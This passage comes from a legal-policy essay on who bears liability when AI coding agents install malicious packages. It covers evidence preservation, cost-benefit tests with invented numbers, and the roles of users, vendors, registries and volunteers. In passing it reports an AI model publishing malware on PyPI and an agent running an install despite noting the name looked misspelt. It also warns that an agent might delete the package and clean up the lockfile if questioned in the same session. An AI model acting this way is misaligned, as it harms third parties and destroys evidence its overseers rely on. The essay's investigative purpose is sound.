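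An ordinary bad install probably doesn't fit that description. When an agent installs a malicious package on its user's machine, it acts at the user's request, and the user isn't a third party. The user's customers are third parties, but the agent does nothing to them directly, since the attacker's code steals their data. A court could read "against" broadly enough to include them, but the developer would have a strong argument that the word covers only actions aimed at outsiders, such as breaking into another company's computers.

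Claude Mythos 5's publication of malware on PyPI is a much better fit, because the model itself acted on a public service and endangered strangers. The case is harder when an agent installs a worm that steals the user's publishing credentials and spreads to other people's packages, because the agent's mistake then harms outsiders only through the attacker's code.

Liability would fall on the model's developer. In a case involving Copilot CLI and an Anthropic model, that would be Anthropic, even if GitHub's harness had failed to make an obvious check. This seems wrong for package choices, since the harness is usually the best place to stop a bad install. Congress could fix this by extending liability to companies that let a model run commands.

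Hashim and colleagues report an 18-month delay before most of the bill's measures take effect, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, those measures wouldn't apply until the second half of 2028. States could still go further. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so laws like AB 316 should survive it.

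## Investigating an incident and dividing the blame

Whichever country's law applies, a claim over a bad package depends on evidence that starts to disappear within minutes of the install. Someone should immediately disconnect the affected machine from the network without switching it off, replace its credentials from a clean machine, and report the package to the registry. The company then needs to investigate what happened before it can argue about who should pay.

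### Preserving the evidence

The investigator should copy these records before anyone starts repairs:

| Record | Use | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile and its Git history | Identifies the exact version, its checksum and source, and the dependency that brought it in | The next install rewrites the lockfile |
| Agent transcript | Shows where the name first appeared, the commands the agent ran and the warnings it received | The tool deletes old sessions |
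| Process tree | Shows which program started the install | The processes end |
| Registry metadata and the package file | Identify the publisher, the upload time and any provenance | The registry removes the package |
| Harness settings and versions | Show which permissions and approval rules applied | Someone changes a setting, or the harness updates itself |

Nobody should ask the agent about the incident in the session where it happened. The question and answer would be added to the transcript, and the agent might delete the package and clean up the lockfile while trying to help.

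A process tree records which program started which. Typically, a terminal starts the agent, the agent starts a shell, the shell starts npm, and npm starts the package's install script. If a developer typed the install command, the agent isn't in the chain. Schneier reports that researchers used such chains to identify the agents that had installed their test packages. But the chain doesn't show whether the user asked for the package, so the investigator also needs the agent's transcript. The processes in the chain may last only seconds, so the company needs security software that records them as they start.

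*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Jones Walker, advises companies to preserve evidence of an agent's permissions, approval gates and configuration at the time it acted. For an install, that means recording whether automatic approval was on, which hooks ran, and which versions of the model and harness were in use.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes letting courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging if logs are missing. This works well for an agent in the vendor's cloud. When the agent runs on the user's machine, the vendor designs the log but the user can delete it, so a court would first have to find out why the log was missing.

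### Finding who or what named the package

The investigator should search the transcript for the first appearance of the package's name, which may be in the user's message, a project file, a web page or an error message. If it was in a project file, the Git history usually shows who added it. If another dependency brought the package in, the agent may never have handled the name, but the lockfile will show which dependency required it. If the name appears nowhere before the agent used it, the model probably supplied it, although the investigator should check that the transcript includes everything the model received.

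If the model seems to have invented the package name, the investigator can give the same model the same request 20 times. If it often produces the same name, the vendor could have found the problem by testing. The investigator should do this soon, because the vendor may replace a hosted model.

Yao suggests four questions that a court could answer from the log. Did a person set the overall goal? Do the agent's recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act? Was the act within the agent's permissions? Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation?

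For most bad installs, the answers to the first two questions are yes. The user wanted date parsing, and the agent chose a package to provide it. Yao would then ask who controlled the choice of method. If the agent had instead installed a cryptocurrency miner, no recorded steps would connect it to the user's goal, and Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect.

### Establishing what people knew at the time

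The investigator should put every event on one timeline in UTC: the upload, the install, the first report, the public advisory and the package's removal. In the March 2026 LiteLLM attack, the first report came 79 minutes after the upload. A company whose agent installed the package before the report had no public warning. A company whose agent installed it between the report and the quarantine might have a complaint against PyPI, but nobody could blame the company for missing a report it couldn't see.

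For a known vulnerability, the date that matters is when a public database listed the affected version. Researchers may have found the flaw months earlier. The database may also have corrected the range of affected versions later, so the investigator should save the entry's history as well as its current text.

The agent's own remarks may also affect how blame is divided. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if an AI system's logs or internal risk assessments identify a danger, the law should treat the developer as having known about it. Under that proposal, the vendor would be in a weak position if its agent wrote "this name looks misspelt" and then ran the install. If the agent wrote it after the install, as often happened in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the remark would show that the model could recognise the problem, but not that anyone was warned in time.

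### Listing the checks that nobody ran

For each check, the investigator should record whether it existed on the day of the incident, who could have run it, how much time and money it would have taken, and whether it would have caught this package. The last question prevents a good deal of unfair blame. For example, a provenance check would not have exposed LiteLLM's malicious versions in March, so it would be unfair to blame someone for skipping it in that case.

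One simple, useful check is whether a package version has a matching release on GitHub. Willison (2026) noticed that the malicious versions of both Axios and LiteLLM appeared on their registries without one. A program could check for this, though many legitimate projects don't publish GitHub releases.

The reason for a missing check matters too. The vendor has to explain a check that it left off by default, while the user's company has to explain one that a developer turned off to save time.

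### Notifying the people affected

The company should warn everyone whose data or credentials the package could reach, and anyone who installed software the company built on the infected machine. It should contact the maintainer through a channel the attacker doesn't control, because a hijacker may be reading the maintainer's email. It should also tell the vendor, the insurer, and any authority the law requires it to notify.

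A useful notice gives the package's name, the exact versions, the period of exposure and the steps to take. It should state what the company doesn't yet know and leave out blame, since the first theory is often wrong. Publishing transcripts can help other investigators. Callum McMahon, who reported the LiteLLM malware to PyPI, published the Claude transcripts that had helped him confirm it, according to Willison. A company should remove passwords and customer data from its transcripts before publishing them.

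### Two tests for dividing the loss

Hand (1947), a federal appeals judge, set out a test for deciding who was careless in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. The case concerned a barge, the Anna C, which broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and hit a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

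He compared three things: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of that harm (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

If a company has a 0.2% chance each year of losing $200,000 to a malicious package, its expected loss is $400 a year. Under the Hand formula, the company is careless if it refuses to spend $300 a year on a check that would certainly prevent the loss, but not if the check costs $500 a year. If the check would stop only some attacks, its cost should be compared with the reduction in expected loss.

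The other test, legal scholar Guido Calabresi's least-cost avoider principle, assigns the loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Under the Hand formula, several parties can be careless, or none, but this principle normally assigns the loss to one party.

### Three cases with invented numbers

In this example, 10,000 companies use the same agent and registry. Each incident costs a company $200,000, and an hour of work, including a volunteer's, costs $100. In a year, these companies can expect 20 incidents from invented package names that attackers have registered ($4 million), 100 from hijacked releases of popular packages ($20 million) and 15 from versions with a known flaw and an available fix ($3 million).

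The table gives yearly totals for the whole group. The figures are invented, except that the registry's review cost is based on the 75 hours a day estimated earlier for PyPI.

| Case | Party | Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | Users | Each company runs its own pre-install check | $3.0m | $3.6m |
| Invented name | Vendor | The harness includes the same check | $0.5m | $3.6m |
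| Invented name | Registry | Staff review every new project for five minutes | $2.7m | $2.0m |
| Hijacked release | Users | Each company sets a cooldown in all its projects | $5.0m | $16.0m |
| Hijacked release | Vendor | The harness applies a cooldown | $2.0m | $14.0m |
| Hijacked release | Registry | A queue delays every release for a few days | $1.0m | $16.0m |
| Hijacked release | Maintainers | A person approves each release with a security key | $2.5m | $12.0m |
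| Known flaw | Users | Each company scans its builds and handles the alerts | $2.0m | $2.7m |
| Known flaw | Vendor | The harness looks up each version before installing it | $0.2m | $2.4m |
| Known flaw | Registry | The registry withdraws vulnerable versions, which breaks old software | $30.0m | $2.7m |

Because the precautions prevent different amounts, the least-cost avoider here is the party whose precaution saves the most after its cost.

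In the case of the invented package name, the users and the vendor were careless, because their checks would have cost less than the losses they would have prevented. The registry was not careless, because its reviews would have cost more than they saved. The vendor is the least-cost avoider, since it could have provided the same protection as the users at a sixth of the cost. No innocent maintainer was involved, because the attacker published the package.

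The finding that the users were careless depends on the assumption that each company spends three hours a year on its check. At four hours, the checks would cost $4 million and the users would no longer count as careless. A small company with only $20,000 at stake would spend $300 to prevent an expected loss of $36.

Now suppose the vendor had put this name on a short list of invented names and sent the list to the registry a month earlier, and the registry had done nothing. Blocking the listed names would have taken an afternoon, or about $400 of work, so the registry becomes the least-cost avoider. The vendor is still careless, because it knew about the name and could have blocked it in its own harness.

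**The hijacked release.** On these numbers, all four parties were careless, and the registry is the least-cost avoider. Paterson, a developer quoted by the Linux news site LWN, argues for a queue because the registry would delay new releases once for everybody. Cooldowns instead require every package manager to add the feature and every project to configure it.

The calculation assumes that the registry can let real security fixes skip the queue as easily as a vendor can exempt them from a cooldown. If the registry's mistakes about exemptions cost more than $3 million a year, the vendor would become the least-cost avoider.

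The result of the Hand formula also changes once one party acts. Users who refused to spend $5 million on cooldowns would be careless if there were no queue, but not if a queue had already reduced the expected loss to $4 million.

If the attacker used a publishing key that had become public, and the maintainer had known this for a week, the blame shifts to the maintainer, who could have replaced the key in an hour for $100. This is harder to accept if the maintainer is a volunteer who was in hospital that week than if it is a company, because the formula includes the cost of the hour but not the person's circumstances.

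In the case of the known flaw, the users and the vendor were careless again. The vendor is the least-cost avoider because a single lookup in the harness would have protected all its customers. The registry was right to keep supplying the old version, since other people's software depended on it. The maintainer had already published a fix and had nothing more to do.

If the agent had told the user about the flaw and the fix, and the user had replied "install it anyway", the user would be the least-cost avoider. They could have taken the safer version in a few minutes, with no other drawback unless they had a good reason to keep the old one. The transcript would be the deciding evidence, which is one reason for a vendor to make sure its agent passes warnings on.

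Nobody knows the real probabilities this precisely, and courts rarely do this arithmetic. Herbosch (2025) warns in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that AI's unpredictability and opacity make the Hand test hard to apply, although that matters less for installs. But even a rough calculation can show which disputed fact deserves the most attention.

### The case for holding the user responsible

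Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". They argue that if a company is held responsible for its employees' mistakes but not for its software's, it has an incentive to replace the employees with software. The user also decides what the agent can access. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company that can configure, constrain and stop an agent probably controls it in the legal sense. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion because vendors' disclaimers leave all the quality checking to the company that commissioned the code.

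Yao makes the best argument against holding the user liable. Someone who hires an independent contractor specifies the result and usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. Similarly, a user who asks an AI agent for date parsing doesn't choose the package it installs. Unlike a contractor, the agent can't pay damages, so Yao would often make the developer liable instead. Oxford Political Review's *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) adds that the law may hold developers responsible for flaws in AI-written code that they couldn't realistically have found.

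The comparison to a contractor is weaker when the user can control how the agent does the work. A company that can restrict its agent to a list of approved packages has more control over it than most people have over a builder. Yao accepts that a user who knowingly chooses an autonomous mode may bear more of the fault, provided the warning was specific and the user had a real chance to review the agent's actions. A default that the user never noticed wouldn't meet those conditions.

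Users are also losing the excuse that they couldn't have foreseen the problem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says that users' negligence is hard to prove because agents' decisions aren't always foreseeable, but that proving it should get easier as the risks become better known. The risk from invented package names is already well known, at least among professional developers.

Schneier and Sanders' examples are mostly about outsiders, such as the passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed. Their argument is a good reason to let a company's customers claim from the company without having to work out which supplier's software failed. It doesn't settle whether the company should then be able to recover the money from its agent vendor.

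### The case for holding the vendor responsible

Herbosch argues that the developer is generally the least-cost avoider because it chooses the training, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety through its prices. The first and third cases above support this, because a vendor can add a lookup once and protect every customer, including those who have never heard of malicious packages.

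Segal (2026) rejects the principle in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* but reaches much the same result. Segal argues that courts tend to mistake the most visible person for the cheapest avoider, even if that person has little control over the system, and that liability should fall on whoever can best observe and manage the risk across many users. But the vendor is already the cheapest avoider in two of the three cases, based on the numbers above, so Segal's objection is really to courts that apply the existing principle badly.

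Herbosch also gives the best reply, which is that users should be responsible for risks they understand. If a developer ignores a clear warning, making the vendor pay would give developers less reason to heed warnings. Making vendors pay too readily could also discourage them from releasing useful but imperfect tools. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the related worry that if specialised agents had to meet a higher standard of care than general ones, large AI companies might leave specialised agents to poorer companies that would build them less well. That seems unlikely for coding agents, which the largest AI companies already sell in great numbers.

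In the published version of the same article, Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives and monitoring will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Speed and uninterpretable decisions are less of a problem for installs, since a program can block a command as fast as the agent issues it, without knowing why the model chose the package.

Insurance is a more serious difficulty. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* supports no-fault compensation for some physical harms from AI if, among other conditions, the remaining risk is insurable and varies from one case to another. A hijacked release can hit thousands of a vendor's customers on the same day, so it doesn't fit that condition well. Abraham and Sharkey's *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) also treats the availability of insurance as relevant to how much liability is reasonable. A vendor liable for every hijacked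 release might be unable to buy enough insurance at any price. It could much more easily insure against liability for only the cases in which its harness skipped an easy check.

### The case for holding the registry responsible

A registry distributes the code and can block it for all users. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) reports that in 2020 the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, asked Congress to make the operators of major open-source repositories liable as if they had assembled the final product. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, says developers used to judge packages by reading their documentation, and argues that trust is now the registries' responsibility. This argument is stronger when an agent installs the package, because often no developer reads anything first.

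The best argument against making registries pay damages is that most have no income to match the risk. The OpenJS Foundation puts the registries' traffic at close to 10 trillion downloads in 2025. If registries had to pay a hundredth of a cent in damages for each download, the total would be about $1 billion a year. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) describes how a small number of staff and volunteers keep registries running while coding agents add to the load. PyPI depends on donated bandwidth that would otherwise cost about $1.8 million a month, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source Registries Don't Have Enough Money To Implement Basic Security*.

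One large judgment could close a registry that nearly every Python user depends on. It could also make the registry accept only publishers who can prove their identity and pay a fee, which would exclude many of the volunteers who write the packages.

The registry can be the least-cost avoider even if it shouldn't be the one to pay damages. If a queue costs $1 million a year and prevents $16 million of losses, the companies that benefit could pay for it. Agent vendors are obvious contributors, since their products cause much of the new traffic. The argument for liability is stronger against npm because its owner, GitHub, belongs to Microsoft and could afford both the queue and the damages.

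### Volunteers

Choi argues that volunteers' code shouldn't be completely exempt from liability either. Under traditional common law, someone who gave away tainted food could be liable. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection, and Choi proposes something similar for "code donors" and the "code banks" that distribute their work. Choi also thinks it's impractical to expect commercial companies to inspect every package they use.

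One objection to making maintainers liable is that many volunteers would stop maintaining their packages. Choi cites an estimate that about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have only one maintainer each. Someone who earns nothing from a package can't raise its price to pay for insurance, and the easiest way to avoid liability is to abandon it. Its users would then stop getting security fixes.

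A volunteer's conduct would be hard to judge, as the case of XZ Utils shows. Lasse Collin maintained this compression tool, which is on hundreds of millions of computers, alone as an unpaid hobby. In 2022, several pseudonymous users pressed him to hand over control. In January 2023, he gave another contributor, JiaT75, who had been building trust since 2021, permission to change the code. JiaT75 added a backdoor in February 2024, and another volunteer, Andres Freund, found it before it spread widely. A court might call Collin careless for trusting a stranger, but refusing help would also have been risky because he was struggling to maintain the project alone.

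In *Questioning the Conventional Wisdom on Liability and Open Source Software*, Meyers and Gibert (2024) suggest a narrower rule, under which maintainers who knowingly distribute malicious code could be liable. Such a rule would not threaten honest volunteers, but it would help few victims because attackers are hard to identify. When they wrote, they knew of no legal case against anyone linked to a malicious package.

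Making companies liable instead of volunteers could still affect volunteers indirectly. Meyers and Gibert think liable companies are more likely to restrict their developers to lists of approved packages than to pay to improve the packages they use, although people often assume they would pay. A good new package by an unknown volunteer might then never get approved, and the volunteers behind approved packages might still receive no money.

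### Sharing the loss

The investigation will often find that several parties made mistakes, so it seems fair to divide the loss among them. The hard question is who bears the share of a party that can't pay. Suppose a customer loses $100,000, and a jury puts 50% of the fault on the agent vendor, 40% on the company that used the agent and 10% on the customer. The company is bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, the customer gets only $50,000, all from the vendor. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect $90,000 from the vendor, which then has to try to recover $40,000 from the bankrupt company.

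In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue for joint and several liability when companies or users deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in written cases, including one about an AI system that deleted business data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's supplier, its user and the AI itself. After learning that the law can't hold the AI at fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

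About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data and put no separate blame on its supplier. When participants could no longer blame the AI, they shifted some of its share to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgments. All of those shifts were unfair only if the supplier should have absorbed all of the AI's fault, which is the point in dispute. If everyone's share should instead have risen in proportion, 26 of 95 judgments shifted blame unfairly to the victim or user. Even the lower figure suggests that a vendor could benefit if jurors believe its agent acted on its own, including in California, where the vendor can't make that argument.

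One objection to joint liability is that jurors might find a rich company slightly at fault just to get the victim paid. The experiment found little sign of this. When participants learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, 10 of their 258 judgments moved across it, compared with 3 of 131 when they learned only about rules without one. But participants were reading short descriptions online, while a real jury would discuss the case and see the victim.

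The stronger objection is that a party with 1% of the fault might have to pay nearly everything. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), joint liability would give victims a strong remedy but could limit innovation. A registry or a volunteer could go bankrupt over a small mistake. Nguyen and colleagues' proposal largely avoids this because it covers only those who deploy or use the AI. However, they acknowledge that it doesn't help when jurors shift the AI's blame to the victim alone.

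In Carroll Towing, the court shared the loss another way, by dividing the harm into stages. The barge's owner could recover for all the collision damage, because the barge's absent attendant couldn't have prevented the collision. But an attendant on board would have noticed the leak and called for help, and nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The owner therefore bore a third of the damage from the sinking, and the two companies whose workers had handled the ropes carelessly bore a third each.

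Package incidents often have similar stages. Suppose that a vendor and a commercial maintainer were both careless, and an agent installed a hijacked release that stole a company's cloud key. The first clean-up cost $60,000. The company then ignored a clear warning for three days, and in that time the attacker used the key to copy its database, which caused another $240,000 of damage. Under Hand's method, the company would recover the whole $60,000 but bear a third of the later loss, or $80,000. Modern courts would usually set percentages instead of equal thirds, but separating the stages would still keep the vendor from paying for the company's delay and keep the company from losing its whole claim because of it.

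Working out any of these divisions can cost more than the loss itself. In a $20,000 incident, a few days of work by lawyers and technical experts could cost that much. A company and its vendor could agree in advance to split small losses equally unless the log records that one of them turned off a check or ignored a warning.
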